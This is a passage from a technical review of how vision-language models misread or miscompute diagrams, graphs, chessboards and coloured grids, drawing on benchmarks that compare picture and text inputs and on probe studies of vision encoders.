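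Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for these scores. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. The results show that the bias persisted in some 2026 models, but they don't cover the strongest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They also provide little evidence about chessboards, where GPT-5 had already done well.

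The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added. They may overlook a missing pawn or a deleted connection just as easily, since nothing in the picture marks its absence.

A model's expectations about a familiar diagram can also hide how the number of items affects its accuracy. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not decline this way on normal images, because the usual answer was correct however many parts there were. A benchmark of standard chess positions or conventional circuits could therefore make a model seem good at reading crowded diagrams when it has only recognised the type of diagram.

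### Errors in an arbitrary graph

Expectation is a much weaker explanation for errors on the graph with ten numbered nodes and thirty lines. Ten numbers have no usual pattern of connections, so a model that leaves out edge 3–7 isn't replacing what it sees with a familiar answer. The same applies to Hou and colleagues' diagrams, because their arrows were random. The diagrams had at most nine labels, and the models recognised the labels well, yet they picked the right connection only 59% of the time.

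Even on arbitrary graphs, a model might still tend to join consecutively numbered nodes or complete an almost symmetrical shape. Researchers could detect this by giving it many random graphs and checking whether the same false edges keep appearing. If the false edges instead connect nodes near a crossing, or nodes next to the true endpoint, misreading is the better explanation. An edge F1 score can't distinguish these cases because it counts all false edges equally.

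Some expectations also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell rises from the edge towards the centre, then changed one cell. The models identified that cell's contents correctly 22% of the time, and 56% of their errors matched the surrounding pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids, but some of the errors may be localisation errors, because neighbouring cells often hold the same number and a model that read the cell next to the changed one would give the same wrong answer. The L-shapes that Gemini repeated in Levental's experiment are harder to explain this way, since they appeared regardless of what the image showed.

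### Expectation when a picture is hard to read

If small print or overlapping pieces make a detail in a cluttered diagram hard to see, a model may fill it in with whatever such diagrams usually contain. People do this more often when they get only a brief look. In Vo and colleagues' test using pictures of animals with an extra leg, people gave the usual number of legs 5% of the time after viewing the picture for two seconds, and 34% of the time after a fifth of a second.

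Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested a similar idea in models by blurring images or adding noise. Their main set of images contradicts expectations, for instance by showing an eagle instead of a parrot on a pirate's shoulder. They measured how strongly each of eleven open models preferred the usual answer with no image, then fitted this formula:

log-odds of the image's answer = a × clarity − b × strength of expectation + c

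In ten of the eleven models, clarity and expectation both reliably affected the odds of preferring the image's answer to the usual one. Blur reduced these odds by about the same factor whether the expectation was weak or strong. For example, suppose a model prefers the image's answer 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. If blur halves the odds, the share falls to 67%, and if a stronger expectation halves them again, it falls to 50%.

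Enough blur was bound to bring back the usual answer, because Vankadaru and DuTell kept only cases in which the model favoured that answer with no image. The additive pattern is more informative because it suggests that expectation influences answers even when the picture is clear, not only when it is unreadable. However, the two effects explained just 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so other factors account for most of it. Clearer images also shifted three commercial models of 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) towards the answer shown in the image.

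Blurring the unexpected object moved most models towards the usual answer, but when Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. This blur made the animal or object harder to recognise, which presumably weakened the models' bias towards the usual count.

None of these experiments varied clutter and expectation together in a diagram. Hou and colleagues came closest. They found that on real diagrams, accuracy on connections fell as the number of labels rose, while accuracy on the labels stayed about the same. But they did not report whether wrong answers matched common knowledge more often on crowded diagrams. Arnould and colleagues blurred chessboards with one to four pieces and found that GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout counted too many. Their explanation is that blurred pixels look like extra pieces, but an expectation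 of a fuller board could also cause the overcounting.

If the effects add up in diagrams as they do in photographs, the riskiest diagrams would be those easy to recognise but hard to check. One example could be a large drawing of an industrial plant that a model has shrunk until an unusual bypass is too faint to follow.

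## Comparing the same problem as a picture and as text

Altered diagrams can show what a model expects to see, but a wrong answer may have nothing to do with the picture. Giving a model the same problem as a picture and as text helps separate errors in reading the picture from errors in computing the answer.

### How the comparison works

For each problem, the full method records three outputs from the model: its answer from the picture, its transcription of the picture, and its answer from an exact text version. The image-text gap is the accuracy from text minus the accuracy from pictures. In the MVGraph study, for example, DeepSeek-Flash had a gap of 100 percentage points on topological sorting.

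Most gaps are smaller and harder to interpret, because a gap is an average and a model may fail on different problems in each form. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on questions about charts. It extracted the right values for 81.1% of the questions, worked out the right answer from given values for 86.8%, and answered 63.5% correctly straight from the chart. From these averages alone, the share of questions on which the model could do both steps separately but still got the direct answer wrong could be anywhere from 4.4% to 36.5%. Checking each question showed that the share was 14.7%.

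Researchers therefore compare the transcription with the answer one problem at a time.

| Transcription | Answer from the picture | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Right | No error |
| Exact | Wrong | Computing error |
| Wrong | Right | The misreading didn't matter, or the model was lucky |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reading error, perhaps with a computing error as well |

The text version helps with the last row. If the model also fails when given the exact text, correcting its reading of the picture would probably not have been enough to solve the problem.

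A model may transcribe a picture incorrectly even when it can read everything in it. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a model lists the cards in a picture and an exact solver works out the answer from that list. Models sometimes stopped before listing every card. This method counts an incomplete list as a reading error, although the model may have been able to read the missing cards.

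### Early comparisons on graphs and chessboards

*Benchmarking and Improving Large Vision-Language Models for Fundamental Visual Graph Understanding* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced VGCure, a benchmark of 22 tasks on pictures of small graphs. The researchers tested 14 models, most with about 7 billion parameters. Qwen2-VL counted nodes correctly 97.8% of the time but edges only 16.4% of the time, and no other model scored higher on edges.

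The language models inside some of these vision-language models were also given the same graphs as text, to test how much of the difficulty came from the pictures. They did better, especially at counting edges, but their accuracy stayed below 45% on every task. The vision-language models therefore seem to have been weak both at reading the graphs and at computing the answers. The comparison isn't exact, because a vision-language model has been trained further than the language model it started from.

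Zhu, Bai and colleagues also trained two of the models on 20,000 exercises with pictures of graphs. InternVL2's edge-counting accuracy rose from 9.8% to 40.5%, so the model could do better than its original low score. However, some of the exercises were to describe a graph, including its number of edges, so the model had practised almost the same task.

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by giving the same model each problem as a picture and as text. Its 3,200 multiple-choice questions cover chess, chemistry, music and graphs, and guessing would score 25%. In the text versions, a chess position is written in FEN, a standard line of letters and digits, and a graph is written as an adjacency matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that shows which pairs of nodes are joined by an edge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models tested.

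| Model | Chess, text | Chess, picture | Graphs, text | Graphs, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 79.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.6 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9 | 73.4 | 97.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2 | 58.6 | 64.7 | 41.4 |

Claude Opus 4.1 could clearly do the computation the graph problems required, so the 58-point gap between its text and picture scores must come mainly from the pictures. On chess, its gap was only 9 points, and three of the five models did slightly better with the picture.

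FEN, the text version of a chess position, is also awkward for the models, so a small gap between picture and text doesn't prove that they read the picture well. FEN represents a run of empty squares with a single digit, and a model may process two neighbouring pawns, "PP", as one token. Tang and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-72B process each letter separately, but its score hardly changed (54.0% instead of 54.2%). They suggest that the unfamiliar format may have offset the benefit of separating the letters.

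Text scores can also understate how well a model computes. GPT-5 scored 99.9% when it received the graph as both a picture and a text matrix, but 79.1% from the text alone. The picture contains no information that the matrix lacks, so missing information can't explain the lower score.

Tang and colleagues link some of the graph errors to patch borders. They found severe errors when a border fell near the point where two edges cross, and the false statements were mostly about the edges and nodes at that crossing. One would expect this if a model has to combine several patches to follow each line through a crossing. But they give an example and no error rates, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether crossings in the middle of a patch cause fewer errors.

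Changing the image resolution altered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that models misread crossings cut by patch borders, because a new resolution would move the borders off some crossings and onto others. A better test would shift the same drawing by half a patch and check whether the errors move to different crossings.

### Exact readings and wrong counts on small drawings

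To further separate reading from computing, Liu asked two counting questions about the same drawing. For example, one grid of 20 nodes has 200 routes between opposite corners that visit no node twice. It also has 324,268 spanning trees, which are ways to keep just enough edges to connect all the nodes without a loop. Because the drawing is the same, a difference in accuracy between the questions can't come from a more crowded picture.

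Many of the drawings are grids of 9 to 36 numbered nodes. Lines join only neighbours in the same row or column, and roughly 10% to 20% of those possible lines are missing. The rest are black-and-white pixel images and small graphs built from loops. None of the graphs has crossing lines, so the study tests the effect of the number of items much more than the effect of clutter in general.

The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low reasoning setting, answered 63% of 392 questions correctly. Its transcription was exact for 115 of the 144 questions it got wrong. It also got the other 29 wrong when given the exact text, so none of the errors clearly came from misreading alone.

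Liu then used a larger set of 921 questions and had the model transcribe each image once, without reference to any question. It transcribed 378 of the 384 images exactly. Of the 413 wrong answers, 389 came from errors in computing alone, 23 from errors in both reading and computing, and one from an error in reading alone.

The 384 images include 156 grids, and the model made only six faulty transcriptions in total, so it read at least 96% of the grids exactly. When it had to transcribe and count in the same reply, it read only 88% of the grids in the smaller set exactly. The two sets contain different mixes of grid sizes, but the drop suggests that having to solve a problem can make a model's reading worse. Gemini 3.0 Pro showed a similar effect when it read the tags on piping diagrams.

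Other models made many more reading errors. The table shows how often each outcome occurred on the graph questions, in rounded percentages.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right answer | Exact transcription, wrong answer | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 54 | 37 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, low | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, off | 18 | 39 | 42 |
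| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low | 9 | 29 | 62 |

For the three stronger models, the main obstacle on these drawings was clearly computing the answer. Flash-Lite misread most of the drawings, so the same benchmark would suggest that its main obstacle was reading them.

The size of the answer predicted the main model's counting errors well. On the graph questions, the odds of an exact count fell 2.38-fold for every tenfold rise in the true answer. At that rate, a model that is right half the time when the answer is about 1,000 would be right about 30% of the time at 10,000 and 15% at 100,000. The odds fell at nearly the same rate, 2.41-fold, when the model received the graphs as text. If misread edges had caused the decline, the decline should have been much weaker with text.

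A model that counts spanning trees by listing them needs at least as many steps as there are trees. A nineteenth-century theorem gives the number from a single matrix calculation, but the models rarely completed that calculation in written reasoning. Naming the relevant theorem or method in the prompt changed the main model's scores by at most 8 points on all but one task. Longer reasoning helped more. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an even chance of being right when the answer was about 1,600 on the low reasoning setting and about 1.3 million on the high setting. Adding edges to a graph usually increases these counts quickly, so accuracy on counting questions can fall with density even if the model reads every drawing perfectly.

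The largest of these grids, with 36 nodes, have about 55 edges on average, nearly twice as many as the graph with ten nodes and thirty lines. The high transcription scores therefore show that thirty edges are not in themselves too many to transcribe. But each node in a grid can connect only to its immediate neighbours, so the model never has to follow a line past other nodes or through a crossing.

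### Where reading becomes the limit

Liu next had the models write programs to do the counting, which removes most computing errors. On the 392 small problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from pictures rose from 63% to 93%. Liu then gave it 24 larger grids, from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 nodes, with 60 counting problems whose answers had up to 38 digits.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|
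| Written reasoning from the picture | 0 |
| Program written from the picture | 6 |
| Transcription and program in one reply | 14 |
| Two readings with close-up checks, then a program | 49 |
| Program written from the exact edge list | 57 |

The model could solve nearly every problem when given the exact edge list, so its failures with pictures must have come almost entirely from misreading them. Liu examined 28 incorrect programs from a prompt that asked for a transcription before the program, and all of them contained the wrong graph. 22 of them gave the correct count for that wrong graph.

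When the model read each of the 24 grids once, it missed 44 of 2,777 edges, or 1.6%. At that rate, it would have missed about 80 of the roughly 5,000 edges in the 156 small grids, but no more than six of those grids had any error. The error rate per edge therefore seems to rise with the size of the grid, whereas the formula pⁿ assumes it stays constant. The cause could be the number of items, the length of the list or, if the model shrinks larger images, smaller print and narrower spacing.

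The missed edges also tended to cluster in the same grids. The large grids have 116 edges on average, so if the model missed each edge independently at a rate of 1.6%, it would transcribe about 16% of the grids, or 4 of the 24, without an error. It transcribed 13 exactly, so the 44 misses fell on at most 11 grids, an average of at least four per grid. If a user finds one missing edge in a transcription, others are probably missing too.

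The model missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal edges (2.7%) but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones (0.4%). This difference doesn't seem to come from the node numbering, in which horizontal neighbours have consecutive numbers and vertical neighbours don't. When Liu turned pictures of the small grids by 90 degrees, the misses moved to the edges that were now horizontal, although the nodes kept their numbers. Crowding is also an unlikely explanation, since an evenly spaced grid is equally crowded in both directions. The difference must depend on how the model processes the two directions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it arises in the encoder or in the language model.

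### A second reading from a rotated copy

If a model tends to miss particular edges in a particular view, a different view may reveal them. Liu tested this with a procedure that uses no correct answers:

1. The model transcribes the upright picture.
2. It transcribes a rotated copy without seeing its first transcription.
3. Where the two lists agree about a pair of nodes, the procedure accepts the result.
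4. Where they disagree, the model looks at a close-up of just those two nodes and decides whether an edge joins them.

Reading each picture once upright and once rotated, with close-up checks, gave exact transcriptions of 86 of 96 new grids. When both readings used the upright picture, also with close-up checks, only 57 were exact. The two upright readings shared 113 missed edges, while an upright and a rotated reading shared only 7 after a quarter turn and 23 after a half turn.

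Both rotations gave 86 exact transcriptions, even though a half turn leaves horizontal lines horizontal, so the gain doesn't depend on turning the difficult edges vertical. It comes from having a second reading with different errors. Where the two readings differ, the close-ups can be used to check which is correct.

The upright comparison was weak in one respect, because Liu ran it at temperature zero. The model always picks its most likely next token at that setting, so the second reading was bound to be much like the first. The result is good evidence that the errors depend on the view, but a slightly shifted or enlarged copy might have worked as well as a rotated one.

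The close-ups provide some of the best evidence about what goes wrong. In the run on the first 24 grids, the two readings disagreed about 207 pairs of nodes. The model judged all 207 correctly when it saw close-ups and was asked about one pair at a time, but it was not reliable when it had to list more than a hundred edges. Unreadable lines can't explain that difference, although the close-ups may also have given the model a sharper view.

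The model transcribed the grids less accurately when Liu cut the pictures into pieces. It got 13 of the 24 grids exactly right from whole pictures, but only 1 or 7 when it transcribed each piece separately, depending on the number of pieces. For each piece, the model had to leave out edges that ran past the border, which added a source of error. Cropped flowcharts caused similar errors in DiGraphHal-Bench.

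The double reading also worked on diagrams that look more like real ones, including circuit boards, floor plans and transit maps. Of 48 large examples, the model transcribed 13 exactly from one view and 35 or 37 from two, depending on the rotation. However, the method requires many more requests to the model. On the first 24 grids, there were almost nine disagreements per picture, so each picture took about eleven requests instead of one.

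### Scores on edited pictures of graphs

In *GraphVerse*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) attribute most errors on graphs to a different step. They tested 19 vision-language models on 11 graph tasks, using graphs of 4 to 16 nodes taken from sources such as flight networks and molecules. Two people with doctorates in computer science provided the human scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on eight of the tasks.

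| Task | Humans | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the longest loop | 100 | 94 | 93 |
| List the neighbours that two nodes share | 100 | 86 | 87 |
| Find the distance between two nodes | 100 | 65 | 58 |
| Find the greatest distance in the graph | 100 | 64 | 57 |
| Find the largest group of nodes all joined to each other | 76 | 55 | 39 |
| Colour the nodes with as few colours as possible | 73.5 | 40 | 36.2 |
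| Count the changes that turn one graph into another | 64 | 30 | 23 |
| Find the largest part that two graphs share | 84 | 6 | 2 |

The models did almost as well as people at finding loops but far worse at comparing two pictures. Across all 11 tasks, people averaged 86%, Gemini 3 Pro 55% and GPT-5.2 46%.

The problems are harder than the short descriptions suggest, because Sun and colleagues altered every test problem in one of four ways:

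- They cut the picture into squares, then flipped one square or swapped two, so that the lines no longer met.
- They split the graph between two pictures and gave the missing connections in the text.
- They coloured the nodes and asked only about the largest connected group of a certain colour, with smaller groups of the same colour as distractors.
- They told the model to imagine a new colour for every node on one side of a given node, then asked for the colours of the nodes in the answer.

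Sun and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers of three models by hand into perception errors, visual reasoning errors and text-based reasoning errors. On average, about half were visual reasoning errors. The share of perception errors fell and the share of visual reasoning errors grew from the weaker Kimi K2.5 to the stronger Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that the main weakness of the strongest models is visual reasoning, not perception.

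In a further test, GPT-5.2 described each picture in words and a language model then solved the problem from the description. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the solver, the score on distances between nodes was 43%, compared with 58% when GPT-5.2 answered from the picture. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models need direct access to the picture. But a description can leave out an edge, a colour or the position of a node, so the result doesn't show how well the solver would do with an exact edge list.

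Training improved the scores, but it may have taught the models more about solving problems than about reading pictures. Sun and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 3,500 extra problems. Its average accuracy rose from 14.0% to 17.4% with training on example answers, and to 34.8% with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts are good. Reinforcement learning on only unaltered pictures raised accuracy to 30.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on practice with edited pictures.

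Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 30.5% to 37.3% on problems with fast solution methods, such as finding distances, and from 7.8% to 33.8% on problems without them, such as finding the largest fully connected group. Both kinds of problem require reading the graph, so better reading should have helped both. The training also rewarded longer reasoning and the correct answer format, which may explain part of the larger gain. On the 2-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 2.8% to 6.1%, below the 7.6% reached with example answers.

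### Why the two studies disagree about the main cause

Both studies suggest that strong models seldom fail on small graphs just because they can't see the nodes and edges. Among the remaining errors, Liu mostly found computing errors, while Sun and colleagues mostly found errors in visual reasoning. The difference could come from the pictures, the questions, the error categories or how the researchers applied them.

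The edited pictures add a step that an ordinary drawing doesn't require. When two squares are swapped, a model must work out where each piece belongs before it can follow the lines. Sun and colleagues count a failure to do this as a visual reasoning error. The same model might have read the original picture without difficulty, but every problem in the test set uses an edited picture, so there is no score on ordinary drawings for comparison.

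The visual reasoning category also has no counterpart in Liu's scheme. Suppose a model reads every node and edge correctly but, when asked to recolour the left half of the picture, also recolours a node on the right. In GraphVerse, this would be a visual reasoning error. In Liu's scheme, it would be a computing error if only the list of edges were scored, but it could be a reading error if the transcription also had to include positions.

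Sorting errors by hand adds further uncertainty. A program can check a list of edges exactly, but a person sorting wrong answers has to infer the cause from what the model wrote. If a model misses an edge and its output shows only the conclusion that two nodes are three steps apart, the mistake may look like poor reasoning. A model's written explanation may also differ from how it reached the answer. Sun and colleagues checked human agreement for a separate score that rates the steps of each answer, but that check does not cover the three error categories.

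The questions differ just as much. Many of Liu's problems have answers in the thousands or millions, so a model is likely to miscalculate even with a perfect transcription. The GraphVerse problems ask for a short path, a small set of nodes or a small number. Some are hard in theory, but a program can easily search a graph of 16 nodes or fewer.

The two studies' results with programs suggest that this difference is real. On the GraphVerse problems, writing programs raised GPT-5.2's average only from 46.1% to 52.2% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 54.7% to 58.2%. On Liu's small drawings, programs raised Gemini 3.8 Flash from 63% to 93%. If computing were also the main obstacle in GraphVerse, programs should have helped more there. Most of the remaining GraphVerse errors probably come from misreading the edited pictures or misunderstanding the edits, though some may come from faulty programs.

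*Vis2State* (2026) sorted one DeepSeek model's errors on 1,709 questions and likewise found that the mix of error types varied by benchmark. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, 43.6% of the errors came from representing the problem wrongly or choosing the wrong rule. A statement such as "half of all errors are visual reasoning errors" therefore describes a particular model on a particular set of questions, and it may not hold for ordinary diagrams.

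### When reading and solving both succeed but the answer is wrong

A model can also be able to read the necessary facts from a picture and reason from them, yet still answer wrongly. Wang, Dong and colleagues call this a composition failure. They test for it with three separate requests about the same question: extract the relevant facts from the picture, solve the problem from the true facts given as text, and answer directly from the picture. A composition failure occurs when the model succeeds at the first two but gets the third wrong.

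A model may correctly read two bars in a chart as 37 and 52, and add those numbers correctly when given them as text, but give the wrong sum when it sees only the chart and the question. The table shows results for five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,077 chart questions.

| Model | Facts extracted correctly | Solved from true facts | Answered directly | Composition failures, share of wrong direct answers |
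|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.1% | 99.5% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| Molmo2 | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 75.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 56.5% |

For four of the five models, more than half of the wrong direct answers were composition failures. These failures would have looked like reading errors in a study that compared only the picture and text scores, because the models did well with text and badly with pictures.

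When Wang, Dong and colleagues split the task into two requests, passing each model's own extracted facts back to it as text, accuracy rose by 11.6 to 25.0 points over direct answers. But telling Qwen3.5 to state the facts first and then answer in the same reply raised its accuracy only from 65.6% to 66.7%. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) similarly reports that models could complete spatial tasks reliably once the prompt stated the relevant facts.

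Training can teach a model to use the facts better within one reply. Models trained to write the facts before the answer corrected 90.2% to 99.6% of their composition failures on charts. Models trained on answers alone corrected 58.5% to 82.5%, so part of the improvement came from practice with this kind of question. In most cases, training models to write the facts after the answer gave little or no benefit over training on answers alone, which suggests that a model needs to write the facts before it answers.

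These failures may be less common in everyday use. Wang, Dong and colleagues generated the chart questions automatically, and each required a comparison, a difference or a sum. On 443 questions written by people, composition failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors and 13.3% of Molmo2's.

They are also unlikely to explain Liu's results, because Liu already prompts for a transcription before the answer, and the main model failed at about the same rate with text. They could account for some of the apparent reading errors in benchmarks that require a direct answer about a dense graph, such as whether a route exists between two modules. The chart questions needed only two values, but a route through a graph may depend on dozens of edges, so a model is much more likely to get at least one wrong.

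A model can also misread an image and still answer correctly. After models were trained to write the facts before answering, 2.7% to 6.3% of their correct answers to chart questions contained a wrong fact, as did 6.9% to 18.2% on a more varied set of questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL miscounted one of three groups of objects but still correctly named the group with the middle count, because the error didn't change the order of the counts.

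## Measurements inside the models

Small classifiers called probes, trained on a model's internal vectors, can help show where the model loses information. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used probes to recover details of circles and crossing lines that the full models got wrong, but their pictures were very sparse. Coloured grids allow the same test on crowded pictures.

### Transcribing coloured grids

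In the Grid2Matrix task, Zhang and colleagues show a model a square grid of coloured cells and a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and ask it to write out the grid as rows of numbers. The task requires no calculation, and because the colours are random, the model can't guess a cell from its neighbours. The image is always 512 pixels wide, so grids with more cells have smaller cells. The table shows the percentage of three-colour grids that four commercial models transcribed exactly, followed by the percentage of individual cells they got right.

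| Grid | Cell width | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 85 pixels | 97.3 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 9 × 9 | 57 pixels | 0 / 65.6 | 97.3 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 12 × 12 | 43 pixels | 0 / 41.5 | 94.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 |
| 20 × 20 | 26 pixels | 0 / 33.7 | 0 / 64.4 | 0 / 87.8 | 47.3 / 84.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 16 pixels | 0 / 0 | 0 / 34.1 | 0 / 38.5 | 0 / 35.0 |

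GPT-5-mini transcribed 6 by 6 grids almost perfectly but transcribed none of the 9 by 9 grids exactly. Compounding errors can't explain this, because at 99.9% accuracy per cell it would still have transcribed about 92% of the larger grids exactly. Its accuracy per cell must have dropped, and the per-cell scores confirm that it did. Random guessing would get about 33% of cells right. Tiny details are an unlikely cause, because a cell in a 9 by 9 grid is almost as wide as a square on a chessboard that fills the same image.

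Gemini 3 Flash stayed accurate on larger grids, then fell from 97.3% to 69.7% and to zero at 20 by 20. Its errors on the 12 by 12 grids were clustered, since independent errors at 99.2% accuracy per cell would have left only 31% of those grids fully correct. The clustering is even clearer for Gemini 3 Pro at 20 by 20, where it got almost half of the grids completely right, so the remaining grids must have had about 30% of their cells wrong on average. That looks more like losing its place or returning an unusable answer than misjudging occasional cells.

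The open models failed earlier. The 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL transcribed no 9 by 9 grid exactly and got 65% and 40% of the cells right, respectively. Qwen's exact-match scores seem to depend on something besides misread cells, so its cell accuracy is the safer measure. On 4 by 4 grids, it reportedly got 96.6% of the cells right but no grid exactly right. If an exact match required only correct cells, every grid would have at least one error, and cell accuracy could not exceed 93.75%.

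### What the vision encoder keeps

Zhang and colleagues then took the encoders' output vectors in these two open models, before the models merge neighbouring patches. They arranged the vectors by position, resized this array to match the grid, and trained one small classifier on 8,000 grids to name the colour of every cell. They left the encoder unchanged.

On 32 by 32 grids, the probes' cell accuracy rounded to 100.00%. InternVL's probe transcribed every grid exactly, and Qwen's transcribed 96.2% of them exactly. These grids have 1,024 cells, more than twelve times as many as the 9 by 9 grids on which the full models failed. The encoders also have a limit, but it is much higher than the full models' limit. At 48 by 48, cell accuracy was 98.8% for InternVL's probe and 72.3% for Qwen's, and at 64 by 64 it was 69.3% and 54.8%.

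Part of this ability comes from training the encoder together with the language model. A probe on the original version of Qwen's encoder, before that joint training, got only 75.4% of the cells right on a 32 by 32 grid. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder improved because of a better method of marking positions and practice with tables, charts and documents. The full model still could not write out the extra detail that the encoder had learned to keep.

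### Patch borders

A 32 by 32 grid is unusually easy because each cell exactly fills one patch, so the probe only has to classify the colour of each patch. Qwen's probe did worse on 20 by 20 grids, transcribing 75.1% of them exactly, even though their cells are larger. Those cells don't line up with the patches, so many patches contain two or more colours.

Zhang and colleagues kept the image the same size and varied the number of cells. Probes recovered a cell best when it lay well inside a patch, less well when it touched a patch border, and worst when a border split it. Within a patch, the cell that covered the most area was usually the easiest to recover.

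A denser grid can be easier to read than a slightly sparser one because of where the patch borders fall. In a 64 by 64 grid, each patch contains four cells, and every cell touches two patch borders. In a 65 by 65 grid, the borders fall in varying places, so some cells are split but others lie inside a patch without touching its borders. These easier cells raised the average enough for the denser grid to score higher. The probes also had blind spots, places in the image where they made more errors regardless of the number of cells or colours. Most of Qwen's blind spots were present before joint training.

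These measurements come from probes on very small cells, so they don't explain why the full models fail on 9 by 9 grids. Each cell in those grids contains at least four whole patches, so a patch border can't obscure the cell's colour. Patch borders are a more plausible source of error for thin lines, small arrowheads and digits a few pixels high.

### Larger models

Larger models did not consistently do better, but Qwen3-VL's 32-billion-parameter version got 62.4% of cells right on 12 by 12 grids, compared with 35.0% for the 8-billion version. Both use the same type of encoder, so the improvement probably came from the language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger language model may partly infer missing visual information, but random colours can't be inferred from context. It seems more likely that the larger model makes better use of the vectors it receives.

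The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 has an encoder twenty times as large as the 14-billion version's, and the probes recovered more information from it. Yet the full model's cell accuracy on 12 by 12 grids was lower, at 39.6% compared with 46.2% for the 14-billion version, which suggests that the language model couldn't use the extra detail.

On 20 by 20 grids, Gemini 3 Pro transcribed 47.3% exactly and the smaller Flash transcribed none, although Flash had higher cell accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also describe Pro as worse than Flash on very dense grids, which is true of cell accuracy at that size, but Pro was much better for a user who needs every cell correct.

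### What a successful or failed probe can show

A probe may recover information that the model has no way to use. In Grid2Matrix, the probe was trained on thousands of grids, while the model received no training on them. To read the cell at row 5, column 7, the probe is given the vectors from that location, whereas the model has to work out which vectors belong to that cell as it writes. The probe also uses vectors from before the merging step, and that step could remove some of the detail. The result is strong evidence that the encoder keeps the colours, but it doesn't show that the language model could have read them without further training.

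A failed probe can also mislead. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested different probes on the same unchanged encoder. Each picture had one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other shapes, and the probe had to predict the target's colour and shape. Under a strict score, the probe also had to be correct on an altered copy in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object.

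In cluttered images, a probe that received the average of all the patch vectors scored 3.5%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. A probe that learned which patches to weight most heavily scored 93.5%. When the target appeared alone, every probe was almost perfect. Averaging fails in clutter because it dilutes the effect of the target. If changing the target alters the vectors of M patches out of N, the average changes by only M/N as much as those vectors do. For a target that touches four of 729 patches, that is about half a per cent, and the variation between the other shapes swamps it. Michalkiewicz and colleagues used simple shapes and photographs, but the lesson applies to any use of a probe to test whether an encoder has lost information.

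### Longer answers

Some of the errors may come from the length of the answer, as on the Gomoku boards. The answer for a 6 by 6 grid has 36 numbers, while the answer for a 20 by 20 grid has 400.

Several results in Grid2Matrix suggest this. In both open models, accuracy fell from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write, though it recovered a little in the last rows. On harder grids, GPT-5-mini got little right outside the top-left corner. The probes' errors showed no such pattern. But Gemini 3 Flash did worst in the top and bottom rows, so the pattern varies between models.

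Adding colours had opposite effects on the probes and the full models. Qwen3-VL's cell accuracy on 6 by 6 grids rose from 69.6% with three colours to 82.2% with ten, although there were more colours to confuse. On the densest grids, the probes became less accurate as the number of colours increased. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied colours act as landmarks that help the model track its position in the grid, while a long run of similar cells makes it easy to skip or repeat one.

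The scores at 32 by 32 may partly reflect the study's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. If each number and each comma takes one token, 1,024 cells use up that limit before any brackets are counted. The study scored every cell of an unreadable answer as zero, which probably explains why GPT-5-mini scored 0%, well below guessing. The limit doesn't affect the failures at 9 by 9, where answers fit easily within it.

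Levental found large differences between two drawings of the same grid that required identical answers, so answer length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A version of Grid2Matrix that asked for the colour of a single cell would be a cleaner test, because the picture would be just as crowded but the answer would be one word.

### Nodes and arrows in small diagrams

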